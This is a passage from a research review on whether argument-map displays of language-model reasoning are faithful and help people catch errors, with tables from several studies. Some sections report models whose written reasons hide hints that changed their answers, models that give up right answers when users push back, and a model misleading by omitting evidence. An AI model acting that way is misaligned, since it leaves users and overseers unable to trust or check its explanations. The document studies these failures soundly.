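where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2 votes. If Glassbox's judges were equally correlated, three would be worth 1.7 votes and seven only 2.1, so moving the slider from medium to max would buy very little. Kohli's judges were older models doing a different task, so these figures are only a rough guide.

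Nowak and colleagues have not yet compared their judges with human raters, so it is unknown how many flawed maps get through and how many sound ones go back for repair.

### A fourth review request

In the Glassbox demonstration, a researcher asks whether to accept a fourth request to review a paper this month. Automatic mode chooses a QBAF. In the first draft of the graph, neither of the two supporting arguments has an edge to the claim, so only attacks affect it. Two of the three judges reject this draft. Two of the three accept the repaired graph, which gives the claim a strength of 40%.

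The researcher thinks the map's confidence in their capacity for more work is too low and raises that node from 0.60 to 0.90. The claim immediately rises to 52%. The researcher submits the edit with a note. The model receives the edit, the recalculated values, and an instruction to either adopt the edit or justify keeping its original map. It adopts the edit and also drops an attack about other commitments, which the note has addressed. The claim rises to 63% in the new map, and two of three judges again accept it.

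Nowak and colleagues describe this as raising the claim from 40% to 63% by correcting one assumption, but the corrected number accounts for only 12 of the 23 percentage points. The other 11 came when the model redrew the map after reading the note. Anyone can repeat the calculation behind the first change, but the second depends on how the model responds to disagreement. Models sometimes abandon a right answer when given arguments for a wrong one, and *Who Flips?* (2026) sets out a way to measure how often. The model's agreement is therefore weak evidence that the researcher has the time. Someone who habitually overestimates their free time could have made the same edit and got the same 63%.

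### Accuracy with and without a map

Nowak and colleagues tested whether drawing a map makes answers worse. They used two models and three sets of questions: HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text; the multiple-choice part of HLE, a set of expert-level academic questions; and StrategyQA, whose questions need several unstated steps. They switched the judges off, so the experiment did not test whether judging and repairs help. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

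| Model | Questions | Chain of thought | Propositional | Toulmin | QBAF | Bayesian | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | HellaSwag (1,000) | 90.0 | 88.0 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 86.5 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | HLE (563) | 20.2 | 18.3 | 20.6 | 19.7 | 16.2 | 18.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | StrategyQA (682) | 84.6 | 84.0 | 79.9 | 79.5 | 85.5 | 83.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | HellaSwag (1,000) | 85.8 | 86.2 | 86.0 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 86.5 |
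| Claude Haiku 5.5 | HLE (563) | 25.6 | 26.5 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 28.6 | 26.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | StrategyQA (682) | 84.6 | 84.3 | 83.7 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 83.6 |

Glassbox concludes that maps cause no systematic loss of accuracy. That seems right for Claude, which scored slightly better on average with maps than with a chain of thought. It is more doubtful for DeepSeek, which did worse with maps in 11 of 15 comparisons and scored about 1.5 points lower on average across all 15. On StrategyQA, its accuracy fell by about five points with the QBAF and Toulmin maps. Each StrategyQA figure is uncertain by about three points either way, so these drops are probably not just noise. Still, the losses are small compared with those in the original ArgLLM experiments when the verdict depended only on the arguments. One likely reason is that a Glassbox model can still use information it leaves off the map.

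### What a rule-based program can check

In the researcher's first draft, two arguments had no connection to the claim. An ordinary program can find this defect by following the edges, but Glassbox left the check to language models, and one of the three voted to pass the map.

Bąba and Chudziak argue that exact programs should check everything they can and leave only the rest to model reviewers. In their October 2026 experiment, they made graphs from 112 short texts that people had already annotated as arguments. They then planted one defect at a time and showed each graph to Gemini 3.7 Flash three times.

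| Planted defect | Graphs | Model flagged it at least once | Model flagged it all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required field missing | 111 | 96% | 93% |
| Two items with the same identifier | 111 | 100% | 100% |
| Link to something that does not exist | 112 | 100% | 100% |
| Circular support | 70 | 97% | 97% |

The rule-based program caught all 404 defects, and the model caught nearly all of them. The graphs had only three to ten nodes, though, and larger ones might be harder for the model. The model did worse on correct graphs. It objected to 11 of the 112, and it changed its verdict on 6.2% of them when given exactly the same input again. It objected to 13.8% of the graphs containing exceptions (statements that block an argument), compared with 5.6% of the rest. In some cases it had mistaken the blocking statement for a supporting one, which would be a serious mistake for a judge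 of argument graphs.

Older models also did poorly on similar tasks. In *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged only 0.35 out of 1 on extracting arguments from text, which includes telling support from attack. But some of those tasks require the model to mark the exact passage, so the average may understate how well models judge edges.

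The table below applies the two kinds of checker to the pump graph. The last three entries for the model are guesses because the experiment did not include those kinds of defects.

| Defect | Rule-based program | Model reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| An edge leads to a missing node | finds it | nearly always finds it |
| V and F support each other in a circle | finds it | nearly always finds it |
| V's readings come from the neighboring pump | finds it only if the records carry pump numbers | might find it with access to the log |
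| The old work order is weak evidence for a new bearing | cannot find it | might find it |
| The misaligned shaft is missing | finds it only with a list of possible causes | might think of it |

A structural check cannot establish that a premise is true, because it depends only on the graph's form. The graph would still pass if V were changed to "vibration has *fallen* for three weeks", because its nodes, edges and fields would be the same. Bąba and Chudziak's program can also confirm that a statement's text appears in the source document, which would catch an invented quotation but not a faulty sensor.

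The Glassbox paper proposes a second layer of checks, not yet tested, in which a logic program works out what follows from the graph. It could flag a graph whose own attacks defeat its main claim, but it would still assume the premises are true.

Completeness is harder still to check, because a program can detect an omission only by comparing the graph with a list. For example, Bąba and Chudziak had a model fill in a field for the type of reasoning each argument uses, but they did not specify the permitted values. In 24 of the 112 graphs, the model entered something that was not a type of reasoning. The program had no list to compare the entries with, and the model reviewer had no criterion to apply. Similarly, a program could report that a graph omits misalignment as a cause of vibration only if someone in the maintenance department had thought to include it in a list of common causes.

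### Stated reasons and real causes

Even a map with true premises and sound inferences may not show why the model gave its answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed this for text in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they planted misleading cues in prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority or worked examples whose answers formed a pattern. The cues swayed the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them.

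Reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, also often fail to acknowledge hints that change their answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave two of them six kinds of hints. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. These rates are somewhat uncertain because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

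Young also searched for keywords that acknowledge a hint. They appeared in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers. This matters for Glassbox because its maps are part of the final answer. If a manager tells the assistant that the bearing is probably at fault, the model might consider the remark at length while thinking, then draw a map that cites only the vibration log and the old work order.

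Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint may make an explanation incomplete without making it unfaithful. They tested three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it changed the answer. But for many of those chains, replacing the whole text with three dots changed the answer, so the written reasoning did affect it. They also found that a hint can influence the answer through a chain that never mentions it. For example, the manager's remark could lead the model to look for evidence of a worn bearing, and the evidence it found could then affect the recommendation.

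They also sampled many chains for each question. When the hint came from a "Stanford professor", the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it approached 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. For hints in metadata or in the marking of answers, extra samples made little difference. So the objection has force for some hints, but it doesn't much help someone auditing a single map, who doesn't learn about the manager's influence whether it makes the map unfaithful or merely incomplete.

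Other experiments alter the reasoning instead of the prompt. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took chains of thought that had led to right answers, changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. With Gemma 2 9B, the change led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge questions and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. Altering a number led to a wrong answer 16 times as often in difficult arithmetic as in school mathematics, so the kind of change was not the main reason for the difference. Apparently a model that can easily answer a question without its written steps often ignores them. A graph of a routine recommendation may therefore reveal the least about what caused it.

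In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted flawed reasoning for a different conclusion into the thinking of 12 reasoning models. A model counted as faithful if the insertion had an effect and the model either kept its reasoning and answer consistent or explained any change of direction. The models failed in 49.7% of cases. They passed 70% of the time on legal decisions but only 24% on writing code. Accuracy did not predict faithfulness, partly because a model fails this test if it silently ignores the flaw and answers correctly. The user then gets the right answer, but with reasons that don't lead to it.

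### Does drawing a graph help?

The closest evidence comes from checklists, grading rubrics, database queries and records of a program's steps. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, chose tasks in which such a structure completely determines the answer. For example, a grade might be the sum of the scores on a rubric. They had 12 models write the structure and the answer, then edited the structure and asked for the answer again.

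Models often gave answers that matched their own structures, but on three of the four tasks, the share of consistent cases fell by about 18 to 23 percentage points on average when the answer also had to match the edited structure. For the largest model, Qwen3 235B, the share fell from 74% to 16% on program steps, probably because it computed the result from the code instead of the edited record. Telling models to treat the structure as authoritative gave small and uneven improvements.

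Models were also more likely to follow an edit that broke a correct structure than one that fixed a wrong structure. This is a concern for any system that relies on users to correct its maps, although nobody has repeated the experiment with argument graphs.

The gap shrank to less than three points in most cases when a program, instead of the model, calculated the answer from the structure. ArgLLMs work this way, using DF-QuAD or a similar formula for the last step. Glassbox does so only in part, because a program calculates the strength of the claim but the model writes the reply and may decline the user's edits. So putting reasons into boxes does not appear to be enough to make them the real reasons for an answer. The answer has to depend on the boxes, and calculating it with a program ensures this at least for the last step.

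### How to test a map

Nowak and colleagues plan to test whether their maps are faithful by changing things and observing the result. In the simplest such test, an experimenter alters or removes the pump's vibration log and asks the model again many times, because its answers vary.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates experiments of this sort. In one case, a model misdescribed the range of a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30. An investigation costs about one or two dollars, so a company could afford it for an important recommendation. By contrast, three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help another model predict the results of such edits.

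The experimenter could also leave the log alone, change V on the map to "vibration has not risen", and have the model continue from there. If it still recommends a new bearing, either V was unnecessary or the model went back to the log. If it changes its recommendation, V may have mattered, or the model may just be following the edit. An equally confident edit to an irrelevant node, such as one about the pump's color, would help separate these last two explanations. If the model also changes its recommendation after that edit, it is following edits regardless of relevance, and its response to the edit of V reveals little. Deleting the manager's remark from the prompt would test for an influence that isn't on the map.

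*ARGORA* (2026) uses a narrower test that stays inside the graph. It removes one edge and recalculates the result to measure how much that edge matters to the graph's arithmetic. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses graphs of measured influence instead of stated reasons. To check them, the researchers remove the inputs ranked most influential and see whether the original output becomes less likely.

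Reading the reasons is a poor substitute for these tests. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted a model 50 times from each step of its solutions to mathematics problems, to see how each step changed the chance of reaching the same final answer. In one solution, the model wondered in two similar steps whether it had made a mistake. One step had no effect, while the other raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. Other models that read the solutions were bad at identifying the steps that mattered. Even after special training, when they picked out the top 0.5% of steps in correct solutions, only 8% to 16% of their choices were influential. Glassbox's judges may be able to tell whether a map is coherent, but these results give no reason to think they can tell whether it is faithful.

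### Using a map as an argument

A map can still help someone check an answer even if it doesn't record what caused the answer. Mathematicians judge a proof by its steps, regardless of how its author found it. A technician can check V against the vibration log without knowing anything about the model. If V and F are true and point to the bearing, they are good reasons to replace it, even if they weren't what led the model to recommend a new one.

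In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) recommend treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, not as faithful accounts of its reasoning. They also warn that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. These positions are compatible if the person checks the argument independently, because the action then rests on the log and the work order rather than on the model's explanation. But we can't safely assume that users will check, since the paper cites studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

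Independent checking is also limited because the model being checked chooses the evidence. Just as a lawyer can mislead a court by omission alone, a model biased towards recommending new bearings could mislead by leaving the misaligned shaft off the map. Checking V and F would not reveal the omission.

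## Finding a planted error: an interactive graph and six text formats

People can check a model's reasons only if they can find the mistakes in them. Two experiments tested this by planting errors in solutions that language models had written. Zhou and colleagues had 125 students check school mathematics, either as plain text or in one of three interactive formats, including a graph. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people compared six text formats. The graph did best in the first experiment and ordinary step-by-step text did best in the second, though neither result is as clear as it looks.

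### One sum in four formats

One problem in the mathematics experiment is to find the area, in square feet, of a bathroom floor that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The width is 60 inches, or 5 feet, and the length is 120 inches, or 10 feet, so the area is 50 square feet.

The plain version presents this as a chain of thought in ordinary text. The interactive chain of thought (iCoT) has buttons that reveal one step at a time. The interactive program of thought (iPoT) presents the solution as a short program that the reader can run line by line, with lines such as "width_feet = width_inches / 12". In the interactive graph (iGraph), each node is a quantity and each edge is an operation. For example, an edge marked "÷ 12" leads from "60 in" to "5 ft", and multiplying the two lengths in feet gives "50 sq ft".

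Unlike the plain text, all three interactive formats also keep the problem and a short summary of its numbers next to the solution, and give each variable its own color throughout.

To keep the content the same across formats, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet tag the facts, steps and calculations in each solution. A language model then used templates to turn each tagged solution into every format.

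The iGraph is much simpler than the pump graph. Its edges show which number comes from which, and it has no attack edges because nothing in a sum counts against the answer. One wrong number in the tile graph nearly always makes the result wrong, whereas in the pump graph the crew might still be right to replace the bearing even if V were false. A reader can check any edge in the tile graph by redoing the calculation, without having to judge how much an old work order reveals about a new fault. The experiment therefore provides evidence about how people find false statements and invalid steps, but little about how they weigh conflicting evidence.

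### The planted errors

The errors came from a dataset that Li, Wang and colleagues built to test language models (*Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, 2024). They had GPT-4 rewrite correct solutions so that one step contained one type of error. The examples below apply their nine error types to the bathroom floor.

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Calculation | 60 ÷ 12 = 6 |
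| Counting | counts 11 tiles along the width |
| Context value | takes the tiles to be 8 inches wide |
| Hallucination | subtracts space for a bathtub that the problem never mentions |
| Unit conversion | treats a foot as 10 inches |
| Operator | adds 5 and 10 instead of multiplying |
| Formula confusion | works out the perimeter |
| Missing step | never converts to feet, and answers 7,200 |
| Contradictory step | finds a width of 5 feet, then uses 6 |

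Three people checked a sample of 180 altered solutions, and 92.5% met the specification exactly. A few of the remaining errors might have been ambiguous, in which case the highest achievable score would be slightly below 100%.

Each student used only one format, chosen at random, and judged ten solutions of four to seven steps. One was correct, and the other nine each contained a different type of error. If students thought a solution was wrong, they also had to identify the faulty step. They had no time limit. The researchers tested 129 students and excluded four who finished suspiciously fast or slowly.

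| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| iCoT | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| iPoT | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| iGraph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Students scored higher on both accuracy and localisation with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text, and the differences were statistically significant. They failed to locate about 34% of errors with plain text and 15% with the graph.

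Zhou and colleagues tested whether participants' ranks differed between formats by more than chance would explain, but they clearly made an error in reporting the results, because they print H = 13.12 with p = 0.004 for accuracy, localisation and time alike. Three different outcomes are very unlikely to produce the same value, so at least two of these results are probably copying errors. The time result is the least believable, since no two formats differed significantly in speed, and the largest gap was seven seconds when times typically varied by about 40. The separate comparisons of each format with plain text have different values for accuracy and localisation, so the main finding doesn't depend on the repeated number.

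### When nine solutions in ten are wrong

Marking every solution "incorrect" would have scored 90%, more than the average for any format. The accuracy figures therefore reflect both how well students could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones and how readily they answered "incorrect".

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgments, separates these. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people checking AI-assisted work. If H is the detection rate, FA is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, then

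d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(FA))

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a reviewer distinguishes faulty reasoning from sound reasoning. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the reviewer needs before flagging something, so a reviewer with a low c flags readily. The careful reader described earlier, who caught 80% of the faulty graphs and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ones, has a d′ of about 2.1.

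The best criterion depends on how common errors are. Suppose a missed error costs as much as a false alarm. The reviewer should then flag a solution if what they have noticed is at least β times as likely in a wrong solution as in a right one, where

β = share of solutions that are right ÷ share that are wrong

When nine in ten are wrong, β is 1/9, so even a faint suspicion justifies a flag. β rises to 9 when only one in ten is wrong, and the reviewer should want strong evidence before flagging. The next table keeps the careful reader's d′ the same and changes only the criterion.

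| Criterion suited to a test where | Detection | False alarms | Accuracy if 90% are wrong | Accuracy if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% are wrong | 98% | 49% | 93% | 56% |
| 50% are wrong | 86% | 14% | 86% | 86% |
| 10% are wrong | 51% | 2% | 56% | 93% |

People with the same skill can score 93% or 56% on the same test, depending on how suspicious they are. So an interactive format could in principle have raised accuracy in the mathematics experiment just by making students more suspicious.

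People do shift their criterion this way. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy, knowing what share were cancerous. When the share was 10%, students missed 51% of the cancerous cells. When it was 90%, they wrongly flagged more than half of the healthy ones. Taking a majority vote of seven judgments increased both error rates, because the typical judgment of these cells was already more likely to be wrong than right.

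Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined results from 29 publications in which people searched images for a target. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. This increase in the evidence needed was larger when people were told after each image whether they were right. Smaller studies tended to report larger increases, so the average may be too high.

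It's unclear how much of this applies to the mathematics experiment. Students had little chance to work out the mix from ten solutions, and most evidently didn't exploit it, since no format averaged even 90%. The larger concern is that if most of an assistant's recommendations are right, a maintenance crew will probably become less inclined to flag them and may catch a smaller share of the errors than the students did.

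The experiment also provides very little evidence about false alarms, because each student saw only one correct solution, which gives about 31 judgments of correct solutions per format. With the graph's 85.6% accuracy, students could have detected 84% of the errors if none of them flagged the correct solution, or 95% if they all did.

Zhou and colleagues defend the mix by saying that nine wrong solutions and nine right ones would have made 18, and they worried that tired students would stop paying attention. This is a reasonable worry, but they could have given each student five right and five wrong solutions and varied the types of error from student to student.

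Localisation is the better measure, since a random guess would find the faulty step only 14% to 25% of the time, depending on the number of steps. The graph's advantage was also larger on this measure, at 19 percentage points instead of 12. But localisation isn't completely independent of the criterion either, since a student who accepts a wrong solution never gets to point to the faulty step.

### Was it the graph?

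The interactive formats differed from plain text in several ways at once, so any of their shared features might explain the improvement. For example, they all include a summary. When a solution wrongly uses 8-inch tiles, the summary shows "6 inches" next to the mistake, while a reader of plain text has to remember the right size or look back at the problem. Adding a summary beside ordinary text might have helped just as much.

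iCoT is the fairest comparison for the graph itself, because it has the same summary and colors and also reveals one step at a time. The graph scored 5 points higher on accuracy, which was not a significant difference, and 6 points higher on localisation, for which Zhou and colleagues report no direct comparison of the two formats. With about 31 people per format, the experiment could easily miss real differences of this size, so it remains unclear whether drawing the solution adds anything.

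The color coding came from an earlier paper, *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with the mathematics study. In that work, models highlighted facts from the question and the places in the answer that used them. In the experiment, 63 students each judged ten answers, with or without the highlights, and had at most two minutes for each. Half of the answers in the pool were right.

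| | Time per answer | Accuracy on right answers | Accuracy on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without highlights | 62 seconds | 78.8% | 72.2% |
| With highlights | 47 seconds | 84.5% | 54.8% |

The highlights made people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. Their effect on overall accuracy therefore depends on how many of the answers are wrong. If one answer in ten were wrong, these rates would give an overall accuracy of 82% with highlights and 78% without. If nine in ten were wrong, they would give 58% and 73%. Highlights improve overall accuracy only when fewer than about one answer in four is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues rightly report results for right and wrong answers separately, and point out that models are usually right, so highlights should raise overall accuracy in practice. However, for a crew about to take a pump apart, accepting a wrong recommendation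 may be far worse than double-checking a right one.

If colors alone had this effect in the mathematics experiment, people should have done worse with the interactive formats than with plain text, since nearly all the solutions were wrong. Something else in those formats presumably helped. The two experiments are only loosely comparable, though, because Nguyen and colleagues used models' own mistakes instead of planted ones. People may find a convincing mistake harder to spot when every fact in it has a colored link to the question.

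Zhou and colleagues looked at each of the nine error types separately and found no significant difference between formats for any of them. They take this as a sign that the benefit is general, because the interactive formats scored higher on most types. But each student saw each type only once, so each comparison has only about 31 answers per format, and even a 12-point gap could easily arise by chance. If a graph helped a lot with spotting wrong operators but not at all with spotting invented facts, this experiment would probably not have detected the difference.

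The students could also solve each problem themselves in about a minute and look for where the model's solution diverged from theirs. The problems came from GSM8K, which is for children in roughly grades 3 to 8, and every participant had taken a mathematics course beyond high school. Zhou and colleagues compare the participants to programmers reviewing code they didn't write. But a technician can't work out the state of a bearing from the text of a recommendation, so the graph would have to help in some other way.

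### Six formats without a drawing

Lim and colleagues wanted to know whether the formats people like also help them check. They had GPT-5 solve problems from GSM8K, HotPotQA (factual questions that need several documents) and BBH (logic and symbolic problems). They kept only the 27 of 140 problems that the model solved correctly in all six formats. They then planted errors in nine of these, either a wrong calculation or a false premise.

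Each of the 50 participants worked with one of the three problem sets. In the error part of the experiment, they saw a single problem in all six formats, in random order, and some of these versions contained errors. They could answer "no error", choose the faulty step, or say that they could not tell.

| Format | How it presents the reasoning | Errors noticed | Located correctly | False alarms | Votes for most helpful |
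|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard I/O | direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | plain step-by-step text | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Self-consistency | several chains and how often they agree | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| Plan-and-Solve | a plan, then its execution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| Least-to-Most | a series of smaller questions | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
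| Buffer of Thoughts | a general template, then its application | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 7 |

(Another five participants saw no difference between the formats.)

Lim and colleagues emphasise the contrast between plain chain of thought, which had 95.5% localisation and 7.7% false alarms, and Plan-and-Solve, which received the most votes but had 57.1% localisation and 19.2% false alarms. They conclude that people prefer structured formats that make checking harder.

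The raw counts make this much less certain. There were two false alarms against five, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time. When the reasoning was correct, answering "cannot determine" also counted as a false alarm, so some of these people may only have been unsure. The preference for Plan-and-Solve comes down to two votes.

The gap in localisation is more impressive. The percentages leave out people who noticed an error but did not choose a step. The gap is similar if they are included, at 21 of 24 for plain text and 12 of 24 for Plan-and-Solve. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance in a single planned comparison, but the evidence here is weaker because six formats make 15 possible pairs and each person contributed answers to several formats.

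The researchers also planted errors in only six solutions for each of plain text and Plan-and-Solve, three from GSM8K and three from BBH, so one or two confusing errors could account for much of the gap. Answers to the follow-up question, which asked people to name the type of error, hint at this. None of the 12 people who found the right step in Plan-and-Solve named the right type, compared with 10 of 21 for plain text. Each format also came from a different prompt, so the solutions differed in wording and length as well as layout. The mathematics experiment controlled for this better by building all four formats from the same tagged solution.

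The uneven placement of errors also makes false-alarm rates hard to compare. In HotPotQA, the researchers planted errors only in Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts, the formats they could edit cleanly. If a third of the participants worked on HotPotQA, about 17 of the 26 correct plain-text solutions came from it, but none of the wrong ones did. The false-alarm rate for plain text would then come mostly from factual questions, while its localisation rate comes only from arithmetic and logic problems. Comparing plain text's false alarms with those of Least-to-Most is especially doubtful, because the two formats had different mixes of problems.

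People noticed between 92% and 96% of the errors in every format, so the formats differed mainly in how well people could locate them. Detection rates may have been high partly because participants saw the same problem six times. By the third or fourth version, they could spot an error because it didn't match the earlier ones. The random order spreads this advantage across the formats, but a crew with a single recommendation wouldn't have it.

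People's success at locating errors also didn't consistently rise or fall with the amount of structure. They located errors in Least-to-Most, which breaks a problem into parts, nearly as well as in plain text, but did poorly with the direct answer, which has the least structure. It is more accurate to conclude that some structured formats did badly than that structure itself makes errors harder to locate.

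A separate task tested whether structure helps people see how the reasoning works. Participants were most likely to notice a change of approach in Buffer of Thoughts (64%) and Plan-and-Solve (60%), two formats that mark such changes. But headings can show the outline of an argument without helping people decide which part to check. Participants didn't agree much about which step mattered most in any of the formats. Agreement ranged from 0.11 for Buffer of Thoughts to 0.37 for self-consistency, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

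### Structure, interactivity and preference

The main results of the two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments changed different things. The interactive formats put the facts of the problem next to the step that used them. Plan-and-Solve and Buffer of Thoughts added a plan or a template, which gives the reader more text to check. Perhaps a layout helps when it saves people from searching for what they need, but not when it only describes how the reasoning is organised. Both sets of results fit this explanation, but neither experiment tested it.

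These studies provide even less evidence about interactivity. Lim and colleagues used only static text, and the mathematics experiment introduced the buttons at the same time as the summary and colors. Zhou and colleagues recorded every click, so they could check whether students who went back and forth found more errors than those who read straight through. Even that wouldn't show that going back and forth helped, because careful students might both click more and find more errors.

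The students who used the graph were the most satisfied and also found the most errors. But each student used only one format, so their ratings don't show which of the four they would have preferred after trying them all. Lim's participants did compare all the formats, and the one they liked best overall was poor for locating errors. They judged better when asked more specifically which format made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong. The largest group chose Least-to-Most, followed by plain chain of thought, and these were the two formats in which people located the most errors. A company choosing a display should therefore be wary of asking its staff which one they like best, and would do better to plant some errors and count how many they find.

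A clearer test of the drawing would give all participants the same summary and colors, show half of them the reasoning as a graph and the other half as text, and include enough correct solutions to measure false alarms. Wang and colleagues came closer to this by comparing graphs with text that contained the same argument.

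## Graphionale: the same argument as a graph and as text

Wang and colleagues built Graphionale, a program that presents the same argument as either a graph or ordinary text. This lets researchers test the format while holding the content constant, which the mathematics experiment couldn't do because its graph came with a summary and colors that the plain text lacked. In an online experiment with 204 people, Graphionale's graphs helped participants reject wrong reasons in hard word puzzles but made them worse at picture puzzles. In both cases, people gave better ratings to the format that helped them less.

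### What ten people asked for

Wang and colleagues first showed a rough prototype to ten people from their own institution, nearly all research scientists or graduate students. Each participant answered two common-sense questions, compared a model's explanation in text and graph form, and sketched a graph they would have preferred.

The prototype had whole sentences in its nodes and only support edges. Participants felt they were rereading the text and had trouble telling what the edges meant. They asked for keywords instead of sentences, and for colors or symbols to distinguish reasons for an answer from reasons against it. They also wanted the graph to follow their own approach of ruling out the obviously wrong options and comparing the rest. One suggested a limit of three or four layers, with three to five nodes in each. Further details could stay hidden until someone asked for them.

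All this makes a graph quicker to read, but not necessarily easier to audit. One participant noticed terms in a graph that were unrelated to any of the answer options and suspected the model had invented them. The researchers concluded that a graph should follow human reasoning and omit unnecessary details of the model's workings. But this could hide irrelevant terms, which are a useful warning sign.

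### How Graphionale makes a graph

GPT-5.4 receives a question and an answer and writes an argument for that answer. Its instructions are to put one claim in each node, mark each edge as support or attack, and use as few nodes as possible. A second prompt shortens each node to a subject, a relation and an object, or to a label of at most six words. Hovering over a node shows the full sentence, and readers can open or close the supporting and opposing branches.

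In the pump example, V might become "vibration / rising for / 3 weeks" without losing anything important. Shortening F is riskier, because it could naturally become "old vibration / caused by / worn bearing". The work order records only that the pump vibrated and that its bearing was worn, not that one caused the other. Two people who checked 180 of Graphionale's graphs found no inconsistencies between the short and full versions, but puzzles probably offer fewer chances for this mistake than maintenance records do.

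The model generates the graph to justify whatever answer it receives, so the experiment provides no evidence about faithfulness.

The graph shows how the argument rules out options with a chain of two attack edges. For example, the fact that certain choices lack four triangles attacks the claim that the answer could be among them, and that claim attacks the conclusion that the answer is choice 1. The reader has to see that the fact about triangles indirectly helps the conclusion, which is called reinstatement. Few of the untrained readers in Petrović and colleagues' study gave ratings that fitted reinstatement, but Graphionale's users went through a tutorial first.

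### One map behind both formats

To produce the text version, a model takes the same map and turns the conclusion and main intermediate steps into headings, lists the premises under them as bullet points, and introduces objections with words such as "however". Both groups therefore get the same claims and the same errors. If a model had written the text and the graph separately, one might have contained an extra mistake or a better reason, making it impossible to tell whether people were responding to the format or the content.

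Even so, the graph and the text differ in more than layout. Readers of the text saw everything in full, while readers of the graph saw short labels and had to hover for the rest. The prompt for the text also includes an instruction to guide readers so that the logic "feels intuitive". When the reasons are wrong, such wording could hide a gap that would be visible in the graph. Some of the graph's advantage may therefore come from being compared with persuasive prose.

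### Word puzzles and picture puzzles

Each participant worked with one format and one kind of puzzle, chosen at random, which gave four groups of 46 to 57 people. In the word puzzles, they put seven objects in order, tracked seven objects as they changed hands, or worked out when someone could have visited a place. The picture puzzles showed a grid of shapes with one cell missing, and participants chose the option that completed the pattern.

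Each participant did 15 puzzles, ten of them hard. For each puzzle, they answered on their own, read the reasons, and then answered again. The reasons supported a wrong answer in five puzzles, one easy and four hard, and the right answer in the other ten, so the experiment could measure both overreliance and wrongful rejection. The system made no separate recommendation, but the model was prompted to state an answer in the final node, so participants could see which answer the reasons supported.

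The table shows how results with the graph differed from results with text, in percentage points. The figures in italics follow from the paper's other estimates. Those figures and the 6-point gain on hard word puzzles were not statistically significant.

| Response | All word puzzles | Hard word puzzles | All picture puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed reasons for a wrong answer | −14 | −20 | *+11* |
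| Rejected the wrong answer and chose the right one | +13 | +18 | −23 |
| Rejected reasons for a right answer | *+3* | *+4* | +19 |
| Accepted right reasons or rejected wrong ones | *+3* | +6 | −17 |

On hard word puzzles, overreliance fell by 20 points and correction rose by 18, so people who avoided the wrong answer mostly found the right one. The graph seems to have helped people tell good reasons from bad ones. Greater suspicion alone probably doesn't explain the result, because it should also have made people reject many more of the right reasons.

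Whether this makes people right more often depends on how often the reasons are wrong. If the 4-point rise in wrongful rejection is real, the graph would improve results on such puzzles only when more than about one answer in six is wrong. With a more reliable assistant, the graph would lead people to reject slightly more additional right answers than wrong ones.

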